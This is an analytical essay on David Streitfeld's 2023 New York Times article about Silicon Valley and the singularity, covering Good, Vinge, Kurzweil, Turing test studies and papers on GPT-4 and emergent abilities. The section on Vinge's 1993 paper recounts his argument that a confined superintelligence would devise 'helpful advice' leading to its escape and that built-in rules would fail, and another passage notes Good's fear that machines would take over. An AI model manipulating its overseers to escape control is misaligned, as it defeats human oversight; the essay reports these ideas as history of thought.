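# David Streitfeld's 2023 New York Times article on Silicon Valley and the singularity

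## The June 2023 article, its author and its readers

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machine or machine-enhanced intelligence changes the world so fast that people living before it cannot foresee what follows. Computer scientists and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s, mostly as a distant prospect. David Streitfeld's *Silicon Valley Confronts the Idea That the 'Singularity' Is Here* appeared in The New York Times on 11 June 2023, about six months after the release of the chatbot ChatGPT. Streitfeld, a technology reporter based near San Francisco, asked whether the singularity was beginning or artificial intelligence was being overhyped. He leaned towards the second view but never ruled out the first.

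A few terms recur in the article and the debate around it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. Superintelligence means a system far more capable than any person in almost every field. One proposed route to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which a machine better than people at designing machines would quickly design a better one, which would do the same in turn. The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed this idea. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to exceed human limits, including ageing and death.

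A large language model, such as the one that powers ChatGPT, is an AI system trained to predict text. The investor Reid Hoffman illustrated how this prediction works in the introduction to a 2023 book, which the venture capital firm Greylock put online. He wrote that if you ask ChatGPT for the fifth sentence of the Gettysburg Address, it will probably produce the ninth, because other writers quote the ninth more often and so it appears more in the training text. GPT-4, the newer model that OpenAI had just released, numbered the sentences and got the answer right.

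### Two meanings of "singularity"

Streitfeld uses "singularity" for two events. In one, people add a computer's processing power to their own minds. In the other, a machine improves its own design faster than any group of scientists could. He describes both near the top of the article and says that either would bring drastic and irreversible change. After that, readers have to work out from context which one he means. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who has done most to popularize the idea, forecasts a merger of people and computers, while I. J. Good was writing about machines on their own.

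The answer to the question in the headline depends on which sense is meant. A chatbot that writes good computer code might be a step towards machines that improve themselves, but it is very weak evidence that anyone will soon connect a brain to a computer, and weaker still that anyone will live forever. The AI entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan, whom Streitfeld interviewed, uses a third, looser sense when he calls the new systems "a singularity", meaning a technological step big enough to speed up much of art and science. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, whom Streitfeld does not mention, meant something much more drastic in the 1993 essay that set out the idea under this name. He described runaway change that nobody could hope to control, and a break with the human past as large as the gap between people and the lower animals.

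### Spring 2023

ChatGPT gained more than a million registered users in its first five days and, by OpenAI's count, a hundred million monthly users by the start of February 2023. Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, announced $10 billion more in late January. It soon built a version of the chatbot into its search engine, Bing, and this version sometimes insulted people. In March Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told a conference that AI had reached its "iPhone moment", as BigDATAwire (2023) reported. The industry had split over how to contain the risks. Elon Musk wanted to delay the next generation of research and Bill Gates opposed a delay, according to Fortune's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation to Big Tech* (2023). Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause, then told CNBC on 16 May that he had known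 it would be futile. On the same day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned Congress about AI and disinformation.

By then the trade press was already using the word "singularity". On 10 April the programmer Simon Willison linked on his blog to a story headlined "The AI singularity is here", about how software developers could use language models in their code. Willison (2023), in *10th April 2023*, said he was not a fan of the headline.

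### The argument in order

Streitfeld starts with technology leaders' high expectations for AI. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, ranks it above fire and electricity. Hoffman expects the biggest boost ever to people's power to do good, and Gates expects changes in work, schooling, travel and medicine. Streitfeld himself writes that Silicon Valley has a new product to launch, "transcendence on demand".

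Streitfeld then notes that the people selling AI also warn that it might kill everyone, which he compares to launching a self-driving car that could blow up on the way to Walmart. Musk sees some chance that AI will destroy humanity. Altman, whom Streitfeld considers the industry's biggest cheerleader for AI, had just signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Streitfeld links these fears to a Silicon Valley tradition of executives with well-stocked bunkers, and recalls that in 2016 Altman listed the guns, gold and gas masks he was storing. Baldur Bjarnason, who wrote a critical book on AI, compares the AI crowd to monks in the year 1000 talking about the Rapture.

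Under the heading "The roots of transcendence", the article traces the idea of the singularity from the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s through Good to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought it might also bring back the dead, and then to Kurzweil, who plans to be alive for it at 97. Rodney Brooks, a former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says believers in the singularity want eternal life without having to believe in God.

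Streitfeld turns to the technology that prompted the article only at this point. Kaplan says that he was skeptical of language models at first, as he had been of self-driving cars and cryptocurrency, but that the models changed his mind. Streitfeld counters by noting that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft are secretive and that companies with much to gain do much of the research. He then contrasts two papers, one by Microsoft researchers who were impressed with an early version of GPT-4 and one by three Stanford researchers who traced some of the apparent leaps in ability to the way people measured it.

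The last part, "Eternal life, eternal profits", is about money. Altman is touring the world to head off criticism while legislators begin to talk about rules. Microsoft's market value has risen by half a trillion dollars in the year, and Nvidia has joined the most valuable companies in the United States. Streitfeld points out that the timing suits the industry well, after the layoffs, rising interest rates and collapse of the cryptocurrency boom in 2022. The novelist Charles Stross says AI really offers corporations a way to replace slow and expensive employees with software. Streitfeld ends on the same idea, suggesting that the singularity might first appear as a tool for cutting jobs.

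That ending depends on much weaker assumptions than the opening does. Companies can cut staff by using software that does part of an office job tolerably well, even if no machine becomes superintelligent or merges with humans.

### Who speaks, and in what words

Most of the article's argument about the present comes from eleven living people. For six of them, Streitfeld uses earlier public statements. The other five appear to have spoken to him, since he gives their remarks without naming an earlier source.

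| Speaker | Who they were in 2023 | Where the words come from | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai | Google's chief executive | Television interview, April | Promise |
| Reid Hoffman | Investor | His book *Impromptu* | Promise |
| Bill Gates | Microsoft's co-founder | Blog post, March | Promise |
| Elon Musk | Head of Twitter and Tesla | Television interview, May | Abundance, with some chance of extinction |
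| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Tweets, a signed statement, a text written with colleagues | Wealth, with a risk of extinction |
| Eric Schmidt | Google's former chief executive | Television interview, May | The industry should regulate itself |
| Jerry Kaplan | AI entrepreneur and author | Apparent interview | A doubter won over |
| Baldur Bjarnason | Author of *The Intelligence Illusion* | Apparent interview | Critic: the talk resembles religion |
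| Rodney Brooks | Former head of MIT's AI laboratory | Apparent interview | Critic: the talk resembles religion |
| Rylan Schaeffer | Stanford doctoral student | Apparent interview and a paper | Critic of claims about sudden new abilities |
| Charles Stross | Science-fiction novelist | Apparent interview | Critic: the motive is cheaper labour |

Because of this split, the critics got to answer Streitfeld's question and the executives did not. In the words he quotes from the six public figures, only Musk uses the term "singularity", and he uses it to explain why nobody can predict what AGI would bring. Pichai was talking about the importance of a technology, Gates about its uses and Schmidt about who should write the rules. It was mostly Streitfeld who connected their remarks to the singularity. The connection is fair to propose, since calling AI the most profound thing humanity has ever worked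 on invites it, but a reader could wrongly conclude that Google and Microsoft had announced the singularity.

The critics also differ in their views. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that bigger models do perform better. He objected only to the idea that they acquire unexpected new powers as they grow, and someone could agree with him and still expect AGI.

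The article's quotations closely match their originals. Kurzweil's press archive, which reprinted the article, edited the text lightly (it replaced "and" with a plus sign in one sentence), so it may have introduced the smallest differences. Pichai's line, from the CBS programme 60 Minutes, matches the version in Fortune (2023) almost word for word. Altman's prediction that AI would make a lot of people rich comes from a tweet of 13 February, which Fortune (2023) contrasted with his remark to venture capitalists a month earlier that the worst case was "lights out" for everyone. Futurism's *What could possibly go wrong?* quotes Schmidt as saying that nobody in government "could" get regulation right, while the archive's copy has "can".

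Two cuts do change the tone. Hoffman's sentence began with a condition, that people make the right decisions and choose the right paths, which a review of the book by Prometheus Root preserves and Streitfeld leaves out. Without it Hoffman sounds like a man issuing a guarantee. Streitfeld also does not say that Hoffman was one of OpenAI's original funders, a detail that would have helped his own case about motives. Musk, for his part, told CNBC there was a "strong probability" that AI would make life much better, and hoped that the chance of destruction was small. Streitfeld keeps the abundance and the destruction but drops the odds, so the two outcomes look closer to even than Musk made them. (The transcript also has Musk saying "a singularity", where the archive's copy has "the Singularity".)

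### The author

Streitfeld covered publishing for The Washington Post from 1987 to 1998, then spent three years reporting on Silicon Valley for the same paper. He then covered Enron and the housing market for the Los Angeles Times, and in 2006 The Atlantic named him "The Bard of the Bubble" for his property coverage. He joined The New York Times in 2007 and shared in its 2013 Pulitzer Prize for explanatory reporting, awarded for ten articles on the business practices of Apple and other technology companies. His contribution was about freelance programmers who rushed to make iPhone apps and struggled to earn a living.

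In the singularity article, Streitfeld again looks at who gets paid during a boom. The article also reflects his literary work. He has edited collections of interviews with Philip K. Dick and Ursula K. Le Guin, and he treats science fiction as part of the evidence. He notes that Stanley Kubrick consulted Good about HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and he relies on a novelist for the argument about corporate motives, where most business reporters would have called an economist.

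### Readers

The article drew little known response. On 12 June, the day after publication, the news site Axios ran a short item, *The singularity is here, again*, which rated the threat "minimal". It argued that experts who could not say where AI would be in a month could not credibly date a singularity, that a godlike machine would provoke a violent backlash, and that the necessary computing power and energy were years away. The first reason supports uncertainty better than it supports a low rating. Axios distinguished machines that improve themselves from people who merge with machines more clearly than Streitfeld had. Both pieces mention the bunkers and complain that AI systems are black boxes, so whoever wrote the item may well have read the Times that weekend. But the item names neither Streitfeld nor his newspaper, and the overlap and the date are the only signs of a link. A day later,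 Tech Newsday's *Silicon Valley's fascination with technological singularity sparks debate* (2023) summarized the controversy and credited Axios.

Oscar Sánchez (2023), a more engaged reader in Mexico City, posted a Spanish summary on a website of Mexico's national university on 20 June, under the article's English title. He followed the article section by section, then concluded, as Streitfeld had only hinted, that the messiah these preachers announce is capital and the salvation they offer is the preservation and growth of its value. His summary also shows where the article is easy to misread. Sánchez grouped Altman with Musk among the people with reservations about AI, though Streitfeld had cast Altman as the chief enthusiast. He also took the Stanford paper as a refutation of the Microsoft one, though the Stanford group was examining a different claim. Streitfeld had presented the two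 papers together without explaining how they differed.

Kurzweil's press archive filed the article on 1 January 2024 as an appearance by Kurzweil. It used Streitfeld's line about the singularity as a slingshot into the future as the heading, where it reads like an endorsement, although Streitfeld wrote it to explain what believers expect.

### Earlier and later coverage in the Times

In 2010 the Times's Sunday business section ran a long feature on Kurzweil and his followers, which the science writer John Horgan called a "puff piece" in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. Horgan objected mainly to the feature's implication that the singularity deserved respect because clever and successful people believed in it, since such people also believe in reincarnation. The feature did mention a sceptic, the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who thought innovation had peaked in 1873 or 1916, but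 Horgan thought him no less of a crank than Kurzweil. In his 2023 article, Streitfeld instead treats the believers' success as a reason for suspicion, because they stand to make money if others believe too.

Seven years before Streitfeld, John Markoff had questioned the singularity on technical grounds. Writing shortly after a Google program beat the human champion Lee Se-dol at the board game Go, Markoff (2016), in *When Is the Singularity?*, listed the singularity among popular misconceptions and told readers that it would probably not come in their lifetimes. He reported that most AI researchers discounted an intelligence explosion, that chips were nearing their physical limits, and that biologists had no good model of human intelligence for a computer to copy. He also cited a 1958 story in his own newspaper that had wrongly forecast a "thinking machine" within about a year for $100,000.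 His point about biology looked weaker by 2023, when language models were holding conversations even though no one had worked out how the brain does it. Streitfeld makes almost no technical arguments, and his doubts would still apply after a good deal of technical progress.

In 2024 the paper went back to Kurzweil, then 76, for an interview. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Still Says He Will Merge With AI*, he pointed to a graph of exponential growth in computing power and repeated that people would merge with AI by 2045. He also said that even a healthy 20-year-old could die tomorrow.

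## The history the article gives, and Kurzweil's forecast

Streitfeld's history of the singularity runs from John von Neumann to Ray Kurzweil in six short paragraphs. Its first quotation is second-hand, from a tribute that von Neumann's friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a year after von Neumann's death. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled one conversation about accelerating technology and changes in the way people live, which "gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Streitfeld writes that technological progress "would yield" the singularity. He quotes the words on either side accurately, but "would yield" is his own phrase, and it turns an impression into a forecast.

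Ulam does not date the conversation or make clear whether he or von Neumann chose the phrase "essential singularity". Streitfeld ends his quotation just before Ulam explains that beyond this point "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue". In mathematics, a function near an essential singularity does not approach any single value or even infinity, so the term suits an unpredictable future better than one in which everything increases without limit. Neither Ulam's account nor Streitfeld's quotation mentions intelligent machines, and Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind.

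### I. J. Good's argument

Machines enter the story with I. J. Good. Streitfeld quotes the opening sentence of his best-known paper, that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultra-intelligent machine", and dates it to 1964. The paper appeared in 1965, but Good's own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, puts the final draft in May 1964, so the date is fair. Streitfeld does not set out the argument itself, which goes like this:

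1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would then follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

The weak points are steps 3 and 4. A machine that beats every human engineer can design better machines than people can, but that doesn't mean it can design one better than itself. Even if it can, each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, so the series could slow down instead of exploding. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Defining such a machine also doesn't show that anyone can build the first one. Good argued separately that if a machine of ordinary human ability were possible, spending twice as much would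 probably produce an ultraintelligent one. In 1962 he expected the breakthrough by 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In the later paper he thought it would more likely than not happen before 2000.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Streitfeld leaves out this proviso, as does New Statesman (2023), which quotes most of the passage but stops just before it. The proviso is alarming because Good expected people to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they would have to trust its advice before they had any other way to control it.

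He later became much gloomier. After his death, his former assistant gave the documentary filmmaker James Barrat a short autobiography that Good had written for an award in 1998. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good wrote in the third person that he "now suspects" the word "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. New Statesman quotes the same document, so the report is sound, although it depends on a single text and Good said only that he suspected it. Streitfeld calls him "an influential proponent" of the singularity and quotes the sentence that Good had wanted to change 25 years earlier.

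### Moravec and the dead

The article's strangest claim, that the singularity would bring back the dead, comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In *Mind Children* (1988), he imagined computers powerful enough to simulate the past in detail, including its people, by working backwards from the traces it had left. Moravec held that a person is a pattern and not the particular matter that carries it, so a sufficiently exact simulation of a dead woman would be that woman, alive again. Someone who rejects this view of identity would consider the simulation only a close likeness, which might comfort her family but would not benefit her.

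Kurzweil has a more practical version of the plan, for his father, who died in 1970. The science writer Adam Becker describes it in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of a book on Silicon Valley's ideas about the future. Kurzweil keeps 50 boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. He wants an AI to combine them with DNA from the grave and with memories that tiny robots would collect from the brains of people who knew him. He concedes that philosophers could deny that the result was his father, but says it would be more like his father than his father would be if he had lived. Becker points out that nobody knows how to read memories out of a living brain. Better robots also wouldn't recover much of what his father thought but never told anyone, which is in neither the boxes nor the DNA.

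### Vinge's 1993 paper

Streitfeld's history has a large gap because it omits Vernor Vinge, who gave the word "singularity" its present meaning. Vinge began speaking about the idea in the 1980s, according to the economist Robin Hanson in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He used it in a 1986 novel and set it out in a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. In 1998, Hanson organized a debate on the concept and invited 34 people, including Good and Moravec, to criticize Vinge's version.

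In the paper, Vinge noted that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within thirty years, so he gave specific dates. He would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Streitfeld's headline is about the idea that the singularity is here. Vinge's forecast would have been useful to Streitfeld's readers, because its 2030 deadline was seven years away when the article appeared and has still not passed.

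They could also have used Vinge's definition. Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: a computer could wake up, a large network could wake up together with its users, people could become intimately linked to computers, or biologists could improve the human brain. Streitfeld describes the first three in some form, including a "global brain", but doesn't explain why they are all called the singularity. Vinge used one name because each would put minds greater than ours in charge of progress, which is also why he thought nobody could predict what would follow. Without such minds, he wrote, there would only be a glut of technical riches.

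The omission most distorts the article's account of danger. Streitfeld presents the warnings of extinction as a "dark twist" on a product launch, which makes them look like something the industry added in 2023. Vinge had named extinction as one possibility thirty years earlier, when no company was selling a chatbot. He also did not think people could keep a superintelligence locked up. He compared it to a person shut in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that also led to escape. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to work would make the machine less capable, and competitors would build machines without them.

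Streitfeld ends by suggesting that job cuts might come instead of the cosmic event, at least at first. Vinge had already expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work as the singularity approached, and he counted this among the symptoms. On his account, job cuts and the singularity belong to the same process, so a wave of layoffs would do very little to show whether he or Streitfeld was right.

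Accounts that leave out Vinge tend to give Kurzweil the credit. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book, credits him with naming the event that Good foresaw.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil did contribute a theory of timing, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. It holds that information technology gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. Exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor in each period instead of adding the same amount. Becker illustrates the difference with money. A person who earns a dollar a day has $3 on the third day and $31 on the thirty-first. A person whose one dollar doubles daily has only $4 on the third day, but $1,024 on the eleventh and more than $1 billion on the thirty-first.

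Computing has behaved rather like the second account. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil calculates that, adjusted for inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or roughly one every sixteen months. Thirty doublings at that pace would take forty years and multiply the starting figure by a billion.

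Kurzweil uses this trend to predict that by 2029 machines will pass the Turing test, in which a judge conversing by text tries to tell a machine from a person. He expects people to merge with computers around 2045, by using nanotechnology to connect their brains to layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. The 2029 date goes back to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which Streitfeld does not list, and the 2045 date to *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005.

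Streitfeld quotes Kurzweil as expecting the second change to increase intelligence a millionfold, while Becker quotes him as expecting a billionfold increase. These figures differ by a factor of a thousand, so neither looks like the result of a calculation. Nothing about the curve makes 2045 special, because an exponential never becomes infinite and looks the same at every point. Kurzweil agrees that he uses "singularity" only as a metaphor for a change that people cannot yet comprehend. He expects people's improved minds to adapt to it quickly enough, whereas Vinge expected people to lose control.

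The main objection is that the trend measures the price of computing, and extending it to intelligence or medicine requires a further argument. Intelligence has no agreed unit that could double. Medical progress can be measured, for example in years of life, but it has not kept pace with computing. Kurzweil himself reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by about 99.997 percent, or more than 30,000-fold, but human lifespan has not increased on anything like that scale. Knowing a patient's genes is only a small part of curing the patient, and researchers testing a treatment against ageing have to wait for people to age.

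Becker also doubts the trend itself. Silicon atoms are about 0.2 nanometres across, so transistors have little room left to shrink. Economists at Stanford and MIT found that keeping chips improving at the same rate took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, which Becker calls diminishing returns. He thinks Kurzweil's chart of accelerating milestones, which begins with the origin of life, mostly reflects how much better people remember recent history. The chart leaves out gunpowder, germ theory and the periodic table.

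Kurzweil replies in the 2024 book that transistors are only one stage of a longer trend. The price of computing was already falling exponentially with the electromechanical machines of the 1880s, he says, and new technologies will continue the trend after silicon reaches its limits. This is a decent answer to the point about atoms, although a trend that has survived several changes of hardware is not certain to survive the next. The finding about research effort weakens Kurzweil's case less than Becker supposes, because the eighteenfold increase in effort produced about a two-millionfold improvement in chips over those years. It is a bigger problem for Good's argument, because his intelligence explosion requires designers to improve faster than the problems get harder.

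Kurzweil defends the step from computing to other things mainly with examples. AI systems have mastered Go, written essays and passed bar exams, and researchers have begun to simulate biology digitally. The AI examples are strong evidence, since critics in 2005 doubted that machines would do such things on his schedule, but the biology example is a promise about medicine.

### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his test in 1950. A machine would pass if judges went wrong as often as they did when a man was pretending to be a woman. *Who are you?* (2026) explains that the pass mark people often cite, fooling 30 percent of judges in five minutes, comes from a separate prediction Turing made about the year 2000. In most modern versions, a judge talks to one person and one machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which.

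Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the first rigorous test of this kind that a machine passed. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. In each game an interrogator chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then had to choose which was the human. In some games the machine had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that a second experiment with 205 new participants allowed fifteen minutes. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator chose the machine as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

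| System | Persona | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | None | 23% | 17% |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators took it for the human far more often than they took the actual human. They tended to trust a partner who made typing errors or did not know something, so GPT-4.5 did not win by displaying knowledge. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". Kurzweil had made much the same point in his 2024 book, writing that an AI now has to dumb itself down to seem human.

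The complaint that the models depended on a script written by the researchers was fair, and a later test in Finland dealt with it. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, gave GPT-5.2 the same description of the game that the human players got and let it write its own instructions. They had predicted that it would fail in Finnish. In 36 games lasting 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 got it wrong and three could not decide. Colloquial Finnish often misled the judges, who took it as a sign of a person. With so few games, though, the result is still compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time.

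Larger numbers of judges can still find a difference in some kinds of writing. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed more than 3,800 people pairs of answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by a GPT model. On a scale where zero means guessing, people scored 1.10 at picking out the human answer when the other was by GPT-4, but only 0.27 when it was by GPT-5. GPT-5 itself scored about 2 at the same task, so people were missing most of the available clues. The judges could not ask questions, as they could in a conversation.

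By the ordinary standard, machines passed the Turing test in 2025, four years before Kurzweil's date, but he has set himself a harder standard. In 2002 he made a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a machine would pass by 2029, and he published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). Three judges must each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. Only a test that the Long Now Foundation arranges will count, according to the clarifications on the forecasting page *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. In 2014 Kurzweil rejected a claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, although accepting it would have suited him, and said he expected a long period of dubious claims, as *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports.

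### Longevity and the 86 percent

Kurzweil's predictions about ageing have been much less accurate. In 2009 he said that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, but it could not. In 2024, at 76, he told an audience at the South by Southwest festival that by 2029 a diligent person would get back a full year of life expectancy for every year that passed, and after 2029 more than a year. People in this field call the threshold "longevity escape velocity". Asked whether anyone in the room would live for five hundred years, he said "Absolutely". The 2029 prediction has the same deadline as the bet.

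This contrast fits the objection to Kurzweil's theory, since he has been right about a task for computers and wrong about a task for medicine. It also matters for his second date, because a merger in 2045 requires surgery or nanotechnology inside living brains, which is closer to medicine than to computing.

In 2010 Kurzweil put the accuracy of his predictions at 86 percent. Becker notes that some independent estimates are much lower, and one problem is that Kurzweil was grading his own work. Some of his predictions did come true. In 1999 he predicted that airborne drones would be common in warfare by 2009, and in 1990 he predicted that a computer would soon beat the best human chess players. But even the chess prediction is hard to score, because accounts of its deadline differ. Becker says Kurzweil gave a deadline of 2000, while The New Republic says he named 1997 and missed by a year.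 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, so Kurzweil was right on either account and the magazine was wrong to count the prediction as a miss.

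## Whether chatbots were evidence of a singularity

Jerry Kaplan argued to Streitfeld that chatbots already have general intelligence because they interpret what a question means, decide what their answer should mean and then put that into words.

The argument assumes that these steps take place inside the model, although Kaplan could see only the text it produced. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was more doubtful. She said in *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, that the systems were powerful but it was unclear whether anything like human reasoning produced their text.

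Kaplan's definition also leaves out many abilities that people take for granted in a mind. Sébastien Bubeck, a Microsoft researcher who tested GPT-4 before its release, gave an example in a 2023 interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*. GPT-4 outscored every human user of a website that offered mock interviews for engineering jobs at Amazon. But those interviews don't test whether a candidate can remember today's work tomorrow, because human candidates are assumed to be able to.

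Kaplan also made the weaker claim that the new systems were "a singularity", if not "the Singularity". Critics replied that chatbots fell far short of the enormous global intelligence the singularity was supposed to bring. That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the singularity had arrived, but it is consistent with Kaplan's weaker claim, which is a prediction about the pace of discovery. Nobody could check that prediction in June 2023, but by the end of 2026 there was a good deal of evidence.

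### The Microsoft paper

Bubeck was the lead author of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 155-page paper that Microsoft researchers released in March 2023. They distrusted standard tests because GPT-4's training data might have included the answers. The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, had hidden a code in it to detect this kind of exposure, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code.

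The researchers invented tasks that they thought nobody had written about. They asked GPT-4 to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested spreading the eggs out on the book in three rows and laying the laptop on top. It wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and a letter in Gandhi's voice to his wife supporting an electron for US president. It also drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams in mathematical papers. When the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked for a unicorn again, GPT-4 put the horn back. This is better evidence than the original drawing, because GPT-4 could in principle have copied that drawing but had to work out which part was missing from the altered code.

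Bubeck acknowledged that GPT-4 could solve some problems from mathematical olympiads but made schoolchildren's mistakes when adding two numbers. It also could not plan. He would give it a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 and ask it to change one digit so that the total rose from 588 to, for example, 595. A person tries a few digits and finds that the 3 should be a 4. GPT-4 composed its answer one word at a time, so it named a digit before trying any. When the digit was wrong, it continued as if that answer were correct and made more mistakes in support of it. Bubeck added that GPT-4 had proved no theorem that people could not already prove.

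Outsiders could not repeat the work because Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and other unwanted text. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful. The day after the paper came out, the scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so outsiders could not tell whether a task was new to the model. Access to the early version would not have solved this problem. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that the researchers themselves called their approach subjective and informal. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, said in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper contained interesting phenomena but also "over-the-top claims".

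Streitfeld quotes the mildest part of the paper, that GPT-4 "exhibits many traits of intelligence". He leaves out its boldest claim, that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete version of AGI, and the failures it reports. Including both would have given him a better example of hype, because they show a company announcing early AGI while admitting that its model can't reliably add.

### The Stanford paper

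The Stanford paper is about emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Wei, Tay and colleagues had argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. A typical example was three-digit addition. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 failed at it, but a version with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, could suddenly do it, while Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion.

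Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), blamed the scoring. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many tests give credit only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, and the answer has *L* tokens, then the whole answer is right with a probability of about *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*^*L*. For an answer of ten tokens this gives:

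| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The middle column improves steadily, while the last one stays near zero and then rises sharply. The first model would probably score zero on a hundred-question test, although it gets half the tokens right. The calculation treats the tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but they found that it matched the published jumps well.

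They connected this to model size by assuming that a model's average prediction error, called the loss, shrinks smoothly as its number of parameters *N* grows. They wrote the loss as (*N*/*c*)^α, where *c* is a constant and α is negative. The chance of a correct token is then e^(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as *N* grows. A jump can appear only when someone marks whole answers right or wrong.

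They tested the explanation in three ways. First, they had four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. With all-or-nothing marking, the models appeared to acquire the skill suddenly as they got larger. When the researchers instead counted how many tokens in the same answers needed correcting, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model sometimes got whole answers right, more often than chance would explain.

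The second test used published results from BIG-bench. Sudden abilities appeared under at most 5 of its 39 preferred scoring methods. In a list that Wei compiled by hand, more than 92% of the sudden abilities came from two methods, one requiring an exact match and the other giving credit only if the option the model rated most likely was correct. The researchers rescored LaMDA's answers using the probability it assigned to the right option, and the jumps in its scores disappeared.

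For the third test, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One network improved gradually at recognizing handwritten digits, but it seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they gave it credit only for getting every digit right in sets of up to five. The first and third tests together are strong evidence that the scoring method can create a jump, because the researchers could remove or produce one without changing the models.

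Streitfeld overstates this result. He writes that emergent properties were a mirage caused by "errors in measurement", and that researchers were in effect seeing what they wanted to see. But giving credit only for fully correct answers isn't an error if people need the whole answer to be right. Wei made this reply about arithmetic, and it applies equally to a computer program that has to run. The paper also provides no evidence about what researchers wanted to see, and it cautions in its limitations against concluding that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

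The result also isn't evidence against Kaplan, because a model that gets 90% of its answers right has the ability, however gradually it got there. It isn't evidence against Kurzweil either, because his forecast rests on smooth curves. Schaeffer drew a more limited conclusion when he told Stanford HAI that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". Even that is optimistic because, as Tianshi Li of Northeastern University told Quanta Magazine, the paper does not explain how to predict which scores will jump or when.

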